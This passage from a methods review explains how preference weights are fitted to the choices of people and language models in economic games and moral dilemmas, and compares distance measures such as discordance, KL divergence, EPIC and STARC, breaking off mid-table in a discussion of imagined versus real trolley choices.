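
The difference in altruism strongly affects predicted behaviour. For example, in the last round of a public goods game where each contributed token returns 0.7 tokens to each player, an agent loses 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes, and its partner gains 0.7. If we ignore equality and the environment, the agent should contribute when its altruism weight is above 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7), or 0.30. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore contribute everything, and one with a weight near zero would contribute nothing.

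Poor planning could have made the language models look selfish in the games, so Abels and colleagues also examined the final rounds, when nothing is left to plan. All three models still earned more for themselves in every game than the weights from the tests predicted.

One possible explanation is that the tests isolate one or two considerations, while several conflict in the games. The games also involve a partner who acts, rather than the passive recipient in the tests. The utility function has no term for reciprocity, although including reciprocity improved predictions of people's choices in van Leeuwen and Alger's games. If a language model responded to a partner's stinginess by contributing less, the fit would attribute some of that response to low altruism. The wording could also matter, since each game was described in only one way.

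Other studies found that such measurements may not carry over to new tasks. Saponara and colleagues found no relationship, on average, between the language models' slider scores and their behaviour in the centipede game. Thomas Cook and colleagues, in *What do LLMs want?* (2026), estimated inequity aversion from choices about dividing money. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, these choices had a clear economic structure but were sensitive to framing, and preferences were less stable in more complex tasks that unfolded over time.

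### Personas with known targets

A persona gives the researcher a target for the fitted weights. Abels and colleagues described their personas in words, without numbers. For example, one was an agent that cares only about its own material outcome, and another was an agent that cares equally about its own and other people's. The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates.

| Weight | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
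|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Equality | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The language models followed the extreme instructions closely in the games, but the estimates barely distinguish a money weight of one third from a weight of one half. The same persona could also produce different weights in different games. An instruction to care only about the environment (a target weight of 1) gave an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.42 in the common-pool resource game. Correlations between targets and estimates ranged from 0.83 in the tests to 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, but the many extreme targets make a high correlation easy to achieve.

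An estimated weight can differ from its target because the language model didn't follow the instruction or because the fit is wrong. Abels and colleagues found that the estimated weights predicted held-out choices better than the target weights did in every game, even after they refitted the error parameters for the target weights. So some of the difference comes from how the language models behaved. Fitting the choices of simulated agents that have exactly the target weights and play the same scenarios would show how much of the remaining difference is estimation error.

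The researchers also tested whether a decision model fitted to one game could predict choices in another. They transferred all the weights and error parameters without refitting them, and compared the predictions with a baseline that assumed a nearly perfect player with the persona's intended weights. In most cases, the transferred models predicted the chosen action at least as often as the baseline did. Models fitted to the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games.

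This is good evidence that an instruction has similar effects across the three games. It is weaker evidence that a language model without a persona has stable weights, because the personas create large differences that are easy to predict. Without a persona, altruism was near zero in all three games, but the environmental weight was higher in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool resource game.

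### Prompting with a person's social value orientation

Saponara and colleagues gave language models real people's slider answers instead of a persona description. In each prompt, the researchers listed a participant's six choices and the resulting score, and told the model to act accordingly in the centipede game. They repeated this for all 56 answer patterns in a human sample and weighted the results by how common each pattern was.

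This brought the language models' behaviour closer to people's. The average gap between their probabilities of taking the pot and people's fell by 36% in the version of the game with an equal split at the end, and by 25% in a version where both players get nothing if neither takes the pot. More prosocial answers in the prompt generally made the language models more likely to pass, as with people.

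The remaining gap was often large. In the version where the pot can vanish, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would have matched people's behaviour more closely than six of the eight language models did. GPT-5.4-Mini matched people most closely in the equal-split version but usually failed the comprehension test, so a close match with human behaviour is poor evidence that a language model understands the game.

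### GPT-4o beside human participants

Lu and colleagues fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. GPT-4o played the same 18 games as the human participants, 50 times each, and stated what it expected the other player to do. The human figures are van Leeuwen and Alger's estimates for their participants treated as a single group.

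| Parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind (α) | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Dislike of being ahead (β) | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Kantian weight (k) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Precision, per point | 0.57 | 0.14 |

A β of 0.61 implies that GPT-4o, when ahead, would give up more than one point to give the other player one point. This fits its behaviour in the prisoner's dilemmas, where it returned cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people.

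The Kantian weight is harder to interpret. A player with this motive should invest more often in a trust game as the payoff from mutual trust rises. In the two trust games described earlier, people invested much more often when this payoff was higher, but GPT-4o invested 98% of the time in both. Choices that hardly vary contain little information about k, even if the reported standard error is small. Lu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o follows a fixed rule of cooperating when possible, without considering what would happen if everyone did the same. They say all four estimates summarise its behaviour rather than measure its motives.

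Their later experiment shows how misleading a literal reading could be. They fine-tuned (further trained) two versions of GPT-4o, one on examples calculated for a purely selfish player and the other on examples calculated for a player with a Kantian weight of 0.5. Neither player minded being ahead or behind.

| Version | Target k | Estimated k | Target β | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on selfish choices | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.22 |
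| Trained on Kantian choices | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.44 |

The version trained on selfish choices would seem more Kantian than the original GPT-4o if judged by k alone. This is partly because the training didn't fully work. This version always cooperated as the first player in the prisoner's dilemmas, even when its stated expectations made cooperating a losing choice. Lu and colleagues also suggest that k is hard to identify when a language model expects others to act much as it does, because the actual game and the hypothetical one then look nearly the same.

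GPT-4o's weights do not represent language models in general. Given the same prompts, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in ultimatum games. Persona prompts also worked poorly on GPT-4o, which cooperated at high rates whether the prompt described it as selfish or as Kantian. The newer language models that Abels and colleagues tested followed their personas much more closely, although those prompts described priorities in more detail and the games were different.

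### CNI estimates for language models

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) applied the CNI model to three older open language models. They used 12 scenarios, each in the usual four versions, and asked every question ten times at temperature 0. The middle columns show how often each one accepted the action.

| Language model | Norm forbids, benefits exceed costs | Norm forbids, costs exceed benefits | Norm demands, benefits exceed costs | Norm demands, costs exceed benefits | C | N | I |
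|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that all three are sensitive to norms rather than consequences, and that DeepSeek-R1 prefers action while the other two prefer inaction. The difference in I is large. DeepSeek-R1 accepted most of the forbidden actions, while Qwen-1.5-14B accepted none.

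The estimates are less certain than the reported intervals suggest. Almost every rate in the table is a multiple of one twelfth, which means that the ten repeats of each scenario nearly always gave the same answer. Wu and Deng report a 95% interval of 59% to 74% for DeepSeek-R1's rate of 67%, which is too narrow if the repeats added almost no information. Treating the 12 scenarios as the sample widens the interval to roughly 40% to 93%.

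The same problem affects the finding that Qwen-1.5-14B is less sensitive to norms when told in the prompt that others will see its decision. N fell from 0.50 to 0.33, but this corresponds to accepting 8 rather than 12 of the 24 actions that a norm demands.

When the norm demanded action, Qwen-1.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1 accepted it more often if its harms exceeded its benefits. The CNI model cannot represent this reversal because C cannot be negative, so their C values of zero don't show it. The reversal could be chance, since the difference is two scenarios out of 12 for each model. It could also come from the confusing wording of questions about blocking someone else's action, which Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suspected had misled their human participants.

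### Coherent preferences and stable preferences

The fits described so far start from features such as payoffs and norms. A researcher can also give each outcome its own utility and estimate these utilities from choices between pairs of outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this and reports that preferences are more coherent in larger language models, meaning that a single set of utilities describes them better. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that preferences measured this way were unstable when the presentation of the questions changed.

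These findings are compatible. Suppose a language model ranks three outcomes A, B, C under one wording and C, B, A under another. Its choices are coherent under each wording, and a separate set of utilities would fit each ranking exactly. But neither set describes the model in general, because the ranking reverses when the wording changes. A stricter test would be to fit utilities to the choices made under one wording and use them to predict the choices under another.

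*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* found that some language models answer consistently enough to fit a utility function, but it also warns that a model that looks principled in a fixed survey may still violate its stated norms in a high-stakes or ambiguous situation. Abels and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which choices changed with the order of the options, the method of questioning or the reasoning settings.

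### Reasoning before an answer and explanations after it

Researchers could also try to infer a language model's weights from the reasons it writes out, but those reasons can change depending on whether they come before or after its answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) classified the reasons that language models gave in more than 600 trolley problems. The reasoning before an answer relied more on duties, while explanations after an answer shifted notably towards consequences. A researcher who read only the explanations would therefore find the language models more consequentialist than one who read only the reasoning.

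A language model produces its answer from all the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer can affect it, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. To measure the effect of reasoning, a researcher can collect answers to the same dilemmas with and without reasoning and fit a separate decision model to each set. If the weight on rules is the same in both, the duties mentioned in the reasoning probably had little influence on the choices.

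## Measuring how similar two fitted models are

Researchers compare fitted models to find out, for example, whether a language model has the same priorities as people. Comparing the models' weights, the obvious method, can be misleading. Suppose a researcher has fitted additive models to the choices of three coastguard captains, with precision fixed at 1.

| Captain | Weight on each life saved | Weight on a broken rule |
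|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 | 7.5 |
| C | 2 | 1.5 |

The Euclidean distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. A is √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 from B and √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 from C, so A seems much more similar to C than to B.

Now suppose each captain can break one rule to save some people, or keep the rule and save nobody. The table shows how often each model predicts the captain will break the rule.

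| Lives saved | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1% | 62% |
| 2 | 38% | 18% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 82% | 99% |
| 4 | 82% | 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

A and B prefer the same option in every row. A and C prefer different options when one or two lives are at stake, which happens in 40% of the cases.

### Separating weights from precision

B's fitted weights are exactly three times A's. B might care three times as much about both lives and rules, or might have A's weights and a precision of 3, and we can't tell which from their choices. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* shows the problem in a formula where a person's precision multiplies all of their weights. If the researcher sets precision to 1 for everyone, any real difference in precision looks like a difference in weights.

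In *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Davis, Burton and Kragt use data from two choice experiments to show that reported weights change with arbitrary decisions about this scale. They also give examples of published papers in which researchers misinterpreted their own results for this reason.

Three kinds of comparison avoid the problem by ignoring the overall size of the weights:

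- The exchange rate is the weight on the rule divided by the weight on a life. It is 2.5 lives per broken rule for both A and B, and 0.75 for C.
- Normalized weights sum to one. They are 0.29 on lives and 0.71 on the rule for A and B, and 0.57 and 0.43 for C.
- Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two sets of weights. To calculate it, multiply the matching weights, add the products, divide by the length of each set (the square root of its sum of squares), and subtract the result from 1. It is 0 between A and B and 0.15 between A and C.

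Normalized weights and cosine distance still depend on the units. If the researcher counted lives in tens, the weights on lives would be ten times larger, and the cosine distance between A and C would fall from 0.15 to 0.01, even though the choices were the same. Researchers therefore need to use the same units for every agent and report which units they used.

An exchange rate has clear units, but it can be very uncertain even when both weights are clearly above zero. Suppose A's weight on lives is 1 with a standard error of 0.4, and the weight on the rule is 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio is about 2.5 × √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 1.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.7 lives, which includes C's exchange rate. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a systematic review, notes that some studies reported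 such ratios without any interval. It recommends either the delta method, which is the approximation used here, or the Krinsky–Robb method, which draws many sets of weights from their estimated distribution and calculates the ratio for each.

A researcher can also test whether two agents differ in more than precision by fitting one set of weights to both while letting their precisions differ. If this fits about as well as separate weights for each agent, she tests whether forcing the precisions to be equal makes the fit significantly worse. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* applies this procedure to four sets of choices between ways of travelling, which differed in how the researchers named the options. The weights did not differ significantly. Forcing the precisions to be equal lowered the log-likelihood from −3028.4 to −3034.6.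 Twice the difference is 12.4 (the article gives 12.8), well above the 5% threshold of 7.8. The names therefore seem to have affected how consistently people chose, but not what they cared about.

Some utility functions avoid this confusion by fixing the size of one weight. In van Leeuwen and Alger's function, the two weights on a player's own payoff always add up to 1, so GPT-4o's higher precision did not inflate its other parameters. Parameters are also comparable only if they mean the same thing for both agents, and the invariance violations in the CNI model show that they may not.

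### Counting disagreements

Discordance measures how often two models prefer different options:

discordance = cases in which the models prefer different options / all cases

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use discordance in their conciseness measure. They calculate this share for each person's questions and then average over people, so everyone counts equally, however many questions they answered.

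The result depends heavily on the test cases. A and C disagree only when breaking a rule saves between 0.75 and 2.5 lives, so the researcher can get almost any answer by changing the range of lives saved that the test cases cover.

| Lives saved in the test cases | Discordance between A and C |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | 40% |
| 1 to 20 | 10% |
| 3 to 5 | 0% |

A discordance figure is therefore useful only with a description of the test cases. If the models will guide real decisions, the test cases should resemble those decisions. The researcher can also report where the models disagree, which here is more informative than any of the percentages.

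Discordance ignores how strongly each model prefers its option. It counts predictions of 51% and 49% as a disagreement, but 51% and 99% as agreement. A related measure, regret, accounts for how much each mistake matters. Suppose software based on C's model makes A's decisions in the five cases. By A's own scores, its choice is 1.5 worse than the best option when one life is at stake and 0.5 worse when two are. The total gap between A's best and worst possible choices over all five cases is 6.5, so the regret is 2.0/6.5, or 31%. Unlike discordance, regret depends on which person's model makes the other's decisions. If A's model made C's decisions, the regret would be 3.0/22.5, or 13%.

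### Comparing choice probabilities

A and B have a discordance of zero, but when three lives are at stake, A breaks the rule 62% of the time and B 82%. Over the five cases, their probabilities of breaking the rule differ by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 32 for A and C. In the cases with three to five lives at stake, A and C always prefer the same option, but their probabilities still differ by 21 points on average.

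The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one model predicts another agent's choices. If an agent chooses an option with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence for one case is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Averaged over the five cases, the divergence is 0.24 when B's model predicts A's choices and 0.70 when C's model does. On average, B's model gives A's choices 78% as much probability as A's own model, while C's gives them only 50% as much. When A's model predicts B's choices, the divergence is 0.11. B's model does worse at predicting A's choices because it makes confident predictions that those choices often contradict.

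Discordance or regret is the better measure for a decision aid that always takes the higher-scoring option, because differences in probability don't matter there. A probability measure is better for predicting what a person or a language model will do, but it can't show whether two fitted models differ in their weights or in their precision.

### Distances between reward functions

In inverse reinforcement learning, the model assigns a reward to every step in a sequence of decisions. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Euclidean distance between two reward functions can be misleading. Multiplying every reward by a large number gives a function that is far from the original, even though the same actions are still best. Two functions with opposite preferences can also be very close if their rewards are small. For example, the weights (0.01, 0.025) and (−0.01,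 −0.025) are about 0.05 apart.

Sequences of decisions also allow another irrelevant difference, called potential shaping. Suppose a rescue boat gains 4 points when it reaches a buoy and loses them when it leaves. If no trip ends at the buoy, every route has the same total as before, so the best route is also the same. In general, shaping gives each state a number, called its potential, and changes the rewards as follows:

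new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Here γ is the discount factor.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It has three steps:

1. Adjust each reward by adding γ times the average reward for leaving the next state, then subtracting the average reward for leaving the current state and γ times the overall average reward. Any shaping cancels out.
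2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution.
3. Convert the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the first step can be skipped if the reward depends only on the resulting state. This applies to the captains if we treat a broken rule as part of the outcome. The six possible outcomes are then keeping to the rule and breaking it to save one, two, three, four or five people. The correlation between A's and C's scores for these outcomes is 0.91, so their EPIC distance is 0.21. The distance between A and B is 0.

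The choice of coverage distribution affects the EPIC distance as much as the choice of test cases affects discordance. If the researcher left out the option of keeping to the rule, A's and C's scores would both rise steadily with the number of lives, so they would be perfectly correlated. The distance would then be 0 despite their disagreement. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all realistic steps, and found that EPIC gave similar results across a range of such distributions.

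EPIC can also detect differences that discordance doesn't. If the outcomes are keeping the rule and breaking it to save three, four or five people, A and C rank them in the same order, but the EPIC distance between them is still 0.18. The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan breaks the rule and certainly saves three people, while another has a 50% chance of breaking the rule and saving five, and otherwise nothing happens. The risky plan scores higher under A (1.25 against 0.5), but the certain plan scores higher under C (4.5 against 4.25), so the two models favor different plans.

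Gleave and colleagues proved that as the EPIC distance between two reward functions approaches zero, so does the regret from following the best plan under one when the other is correct. But the bound on regret is loose, so a small but nonzero distance guarantees very little. In a problem with 10 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound could be as large as 32,000 times the distance multiplied by the typical size of the rewards.

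STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics also ignore reward differences that average out over an action's random outcomes. If an action leads equally often to two outcomes, rewarding them 10 and 0 is equivalent to rewarding each 5. A STARC metric removes these differences and any shaping, divides each reward function by its size, and measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all plans in the same order. They also prove that it gives an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible totals. EPIC gives neither bound on this kind of regret.

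The lower bound depends on knowing how actions affect the environment. Gleave and colleagues note that if actions had no effect, every plan would do equally well and regret would be zero however much the reward functions differed. EPIC does not depend on the environment, so it is more suitable when the fitted model will be used in unknown conditions.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC metric and 0.78 for EPIC. The correlation also depended on how size and distance were measured, and one combination of measures reduced it to 0.05 for an EPIC-based metric.

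### Distances between preference orderings

Some models have no weights. A CP-net (conditional preference network), for example, consists of statements such as "if meat is served, I prefer red wine to white", which put some outcomes in order and leave others unordered. *CPMetric* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) compares CP-nets by counting the pairs of outcomes that they order differently, a measure called the Kendall tau distance. A reversed pair adds 1 to the distance, and a pair that only one CP-net orders adds a penalty between 0.5 and 1.

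This is much like discordance, except that it covers every possible pair of outcomes. Suppose someone prefers keeping a promise to breaking it. If she keeps it, she would rather say nothing about it, and if she breaks it, she would rather tell the other person. Her ranking from best to worst is:

1. keep it and say nothing
2. keep it and tell
3. break it and tell
4. break it and say nothing

If she instead preferred to say nothing after breaking a promise, the distance would be 1.5 out of 6 pairs, with a penalty of 0.5. If she preferred breaking promises to keeping them, it would be 4 out of 6. The size of the effect depends on which statement changes, so counting the statements that differ would be misleading.

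The number of outcomes doubles with each added yes-or-no feature, so calculating the exact distance soon becomes impractical. Loreggia and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from the statements alone. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes software that uses such distances. It follows a person's preferences only if they are close enough to a set of ethical priorities, and otherwise looks for a compromise. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) models judgments about breaking rules by extending CP-nets to people who are indifferent about some features.

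### Choosing a measure

The table gives the values for the three captains over the five original cases.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | What it ignores | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5.4 | 1.4 | Whether a gap comes from weights or precision | On normalized weights in the same units |
| Cosine distance | 0 | 0.15 | The overall size of the weights | To compare priorities when the units are settled |
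| Discordance | 0% | 40% | The strength of preferences | For systems that always take the higher-scoring option |
| Regret | 0% | 31% or 13% | Mistakes that cost nothing | When one model will make another agent's decisions |
| Average gap in probability | 16 points | 32 points | Why the probabilities differ | To compare actual behaviour |
| Divergence (predicting A) | 0.24 | 0.70 | Why the prediction fails | To find out how well one model predicts another agent |
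| EPIC | 0 | 0.21 | Scale, shaping and the environment | For sequences of decisions in changing environments |
| STARC | 0 | Depends on the environment | Scale, shaping and differences that chance averages out | For sequences of decisions in a known environment |

### How noise inflates distances

So far we have treated the weights as known. Fitted weights contain errors, and because a distance can't be negative, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Two models fitted to different answers from the same agent will almost always be some distance apart. For Euclidean distance,

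average squared distance between fits = true squared distance + squared standard errors of all the weights in both fits

Suppose each normalized weight has a standard error of 0.1. Two fits of captain A would typically be √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.20 apart, although the true distance is 0. That is half the true distance of 0.40 between A and C. The measured distance between A and C would typically be about 0.45.

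Skalse and colleagues had this problem when they estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm. A reward function and a shaped version of it have a true distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the opposite function. The order was right, so the estimates could still rank reward functions by similarity, but a reader who saw only the 0.90 would think that two equivalent functions were quite different.

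Partial pooling has the opposite effect within a group. In the earlier example, the combined estimate gave 31% of the weight to a person's own estimate and the rest to the group average. Two members of that group whose own estimates are 1.0 and 0.2 would have combined estimates of 0.58 and 0.34, so a gap of 0.80 shrinks to about 0.25. Pooling can also create a gap between groups. Suppose two people's answers both give an estimate of 0.5, but one person's group has an average of 0.4 and the other's has an average of 0.1. Their combined estimates would be 0.43 and 0.22. If a researcher used these estimates to show that people resemble their own group, the result would come partly from the fitting method.

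The simplest of several ways to deal with noise is to measure a split-half distance. The researcher randomly divides each agent's answers into halves, fits a model to each half, and compares the distance between fits from the same agent with the distance between fits from different agents. Every fit should use the same number of answers. With half the answers, two fits of captain A would typically be 0.28 apart rather than 0.20, so comparing the split-half distance with the distance between full fits would exaggerate the noise. For a language model, the two halves should also use different wordings of the questions.

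A Bayesian model gives a posterior distribution of the distance. The researcher draws weights for both agents from the posterior, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this thousands of times. This preserves the uncertainty that combined estimates leave out. But every distance drawn will be above zero even if the agents are identical, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that they differ. It is more useful to report the probability that the distance exceeds a level that would matter, such as a discordance of 10%.

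A permutation test checks whether the distance could be due to chance. If two agents answered the same questions, the researcher randomly swaps their answers to some of the questions, refits both models and measures the distance again. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. To compare groups, the researcher should shuffle people between groups and keep each person's answers together, because those answers are related. A significant result shows only that the agents' choice probabilities differ. To find out whether their weights differ, the researcher needs the test described earlier, which allows the agents separate precisions.

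### Language models' distance from people

In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Kazuhiro Takemoto measured how far language models' judgments are from people's on the self-driving-car dilemmas. He tested 75 configurations, ranging from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. Some were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. Each configuration judged 10,000 dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering.

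Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for each configuration and measured their Euclidean distance from the nine human values. Larger language models were generally closer to people, with the distance roughly proportional to size^(−0.10). Increasing the size tenfold therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Size explained half of the variation between configurations (R² = 0.50), and the distances varied less among larger models.

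Reasoning models were also closer to people, especially when they were small. Release date made no significant difference after Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the language models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a slow trend would be hard to detect. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates, because their developers don't publish them.

The distance measure makes these results hard to interpret. AMCEs shrink towards zero as answers become more random, so they mix priorities with precision in the same way as raw weights. Suppose people have an AMCE of 0.50 for each of two features:

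| Language model | AMCEs | Euclidean distance from people | Cosine distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same priorities, but half its answers are random | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Gives much less weight to the second feature | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Both language models are equally far from people by Euclidean distance, but only the second has different priorities. Larger language models could be closer to people because they answer less randomly, even if their priorities are the same as those of smaller models. A very decisive language model could also seem far from people even if it agreed with the majority on every dilemma, because the human AMCEs average over millions of people who disagree. Takemoto lists the nine AMCEs for each configuration, so someone could calculate the cosine distances and check whether they also fall as models get larger.

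### Comparing 39 language models with one another

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, the economist Avner Seror compared 39 language models, which he tested in October 2024. Newer models have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The study is still a good example of how to compare agents whose choices are too inconsistent for any utility function to fit exactly.

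Each language model rated its agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. The statements said that it is morally acceptable to:

- withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient
- use personal data without consent for society's benefit
- accept some risk to a few people in order to save many
- restrict individual autonomy for the common good

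After one free answer, the model had to choose from 100 sets of ratings in each of 160 rounds. Every set met a budget in which one statement counted double, so changing one statement's rating meant a trade-off with the others. The budget changed from round to round, so Seror could test the choices against GARP.

Seror compared each language model's efficiency index with those of 1,000 simulated random choosers. Of the 39 language models, seven scored higher than 95% of the random choosers, and two of those scored higher than 99%. If all 39 had answered at random, about two would have passed the 5% test by luck, so there is evidence of some consistency. But the consistency was weak, since the seven had efficiency indices between 0.33 and 0.42, far below the 0.95 that Andreoni and Miller required of their students. Seror notes that this partly reflects the design, because the 100 options might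 not have included the one a language model would have preferred. Oddly, the smallest version of Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, passed the 5% test, while GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters failed.

Seror then fitted a utility function to each of the seven:

utility = −½ × sum over statements of [importance × (rating − ideal rating)²]

The ideal ratings were all between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the midpoint of 2.5. The importance weights, which sum to one, were between 0.14 and 0.25. A language model that chose at random would probably also have ideal ratings near the midpoint and nearly equal weights, so these similarities may not reflect real agreement. Llama 3.2 rated every statement 0 in its free answer, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that it may have censored itself in the free answer, but noise in the other 160 rounds could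 explain the gap just as well.

Because the seven language models' choices were not fully consistent, Seror relied more on a comparison that does not use a utility function. He created 500 data sets, each with 20 random rounds from each language model. In each data set, he sorted the language models into types so that the combined choices within a type were about as consistent as the choices of the least consistent language model. The similarity of two language models is the share of data sets in which they were the same type.

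Similarity ranged from 24%, between a preview version of GPT-4 and Llama 3.2, to 48%, for each pair among Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen1.5-110B. The paper gives an average of 30%, but the 21 pairs in its table average 35%. The 30% average appears to include each language model's comparison with itself, counted as zero.

Seror interprets these results as evidence of a shared core of moral reasoning, probably inherited from similar training data. The percentages alone can't establish this. They don't measure how often two language models made the same choice, since very different choices can still be jointly consistent. They also lack baselines. If two samples of rounds from the same language model were the same type only half the time, 48% would mean that two language models were almost indistinguishable. If two random choosers matched 30% of the time, chance would account for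 most of the similarity. Running the same procedure on split halves of each language model's choices, and on simulated random choosers, would provide both baselines.

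## What a fitted weight does and does not say about the agent

Suppose a participant's choices in dictator games give her an altruism weight of 0.35, and the fitted model passes all the checks described earlier. A researcher might draw any of three conclusions, each needing more evidence than the one before:

- She will make similar choices in similar games.
- She will be about as generous in other settings, such as when a colleague asks for help.
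- She gives because she cares about other people's welfare.

Held-out choices from the same questionnaire can test whether she makes similar choices in similar games. They provide no evidence about what she would do in other settings and very little about her reasons.

### When the same choice comes up again

Fitted weights usually predict similar choices fairly well. For example, additive models predicted about three-quarters of held-out Moral Machine answers. But the weights may predict less well when two choices are less similar than they look.

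*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) reports two studies in which 794 participants faced a real dilemma. Two people were about to receive a painful but safe electric shock. The participant could do nothing or redirect the electricity to a third person by walking up and pressing a button on that person's shoulder. After watching the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again.

About a third of the participants switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The psychologist Dries Bostyn, who ran the experiment with colleagues, writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that a participant's first decision did not help predict the second. That is compatible with two-thirds of them repeating their choice. If 79% of participants had picked the more popular option each time, and their two choices had been unrelated, 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 33% would have switched.

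Both times, the participant could act to reduce the number of people shocked from two to one. A model with weights only on acting and on the number of shocks would make the same prediction both times. To predict the switches, it would need a feature for who had already suffered. Many real decisions affect the same people repeatedly, but most questionnaires introduce new characters in every dilemma, so they can't show that this feature matters.

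### Imagined choices and real ones

Most of the dilemmas in this field are imaginary. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) tested how much that matters. They gave 20 participants £20 each and told them another person would receive 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the participant could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 would prevent it. At the end, the experimenters would multiply the remaining money by a random number of up to ten. The participants watched prerecorded videos of the shocks, believing they were live. Another 26 people only read a short description of the situation and said what they would do.

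| | Short description | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount kept, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |
| Participants who kept something | 7% | 100% |

Most people surveyed about the experiment did not expect this. Of the 88 respondents, 74% thought participants would keep less money when the choice was real.

A model fitted to the imagined choices would greatly overestimate what people would pay to prevent someone else's pain. But the groups also did different tasks, since one answered a single question and the other made 20 decisions. FeldmanHall and colleagues therefore gave three more groups increasingly detailed imaginary versions, and participants kept more money as the detail increased. In the most detailed version, 15 participants met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, but with imaginary money and imaginary shocks. They kept about as much as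 the participants with real money. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a difference of about £3, but not one of £11. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how little the short description conveyed about the situation, rather than from the money being imaginary.

### Do imagined choices predict what a person will do?

FeldmanHall and colleagues compared different groups, so their results don't show whether the people who are most generous in imagination are also the most generous in practice. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested the same people in imaginary and apparently real dilemmas. Participants first rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice one person for several in ten imaginary dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory with five mice in one cage and one in another. The experimenter said that the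 five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas and then read a description of the mouse dilemma.

Of those who faced real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who imagined the situation. The table shows how well the ratings predicted who would press it. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship. The intervals are calculated from the odds ratios and test statistics that the researchers report.

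| Mouse dilemma | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
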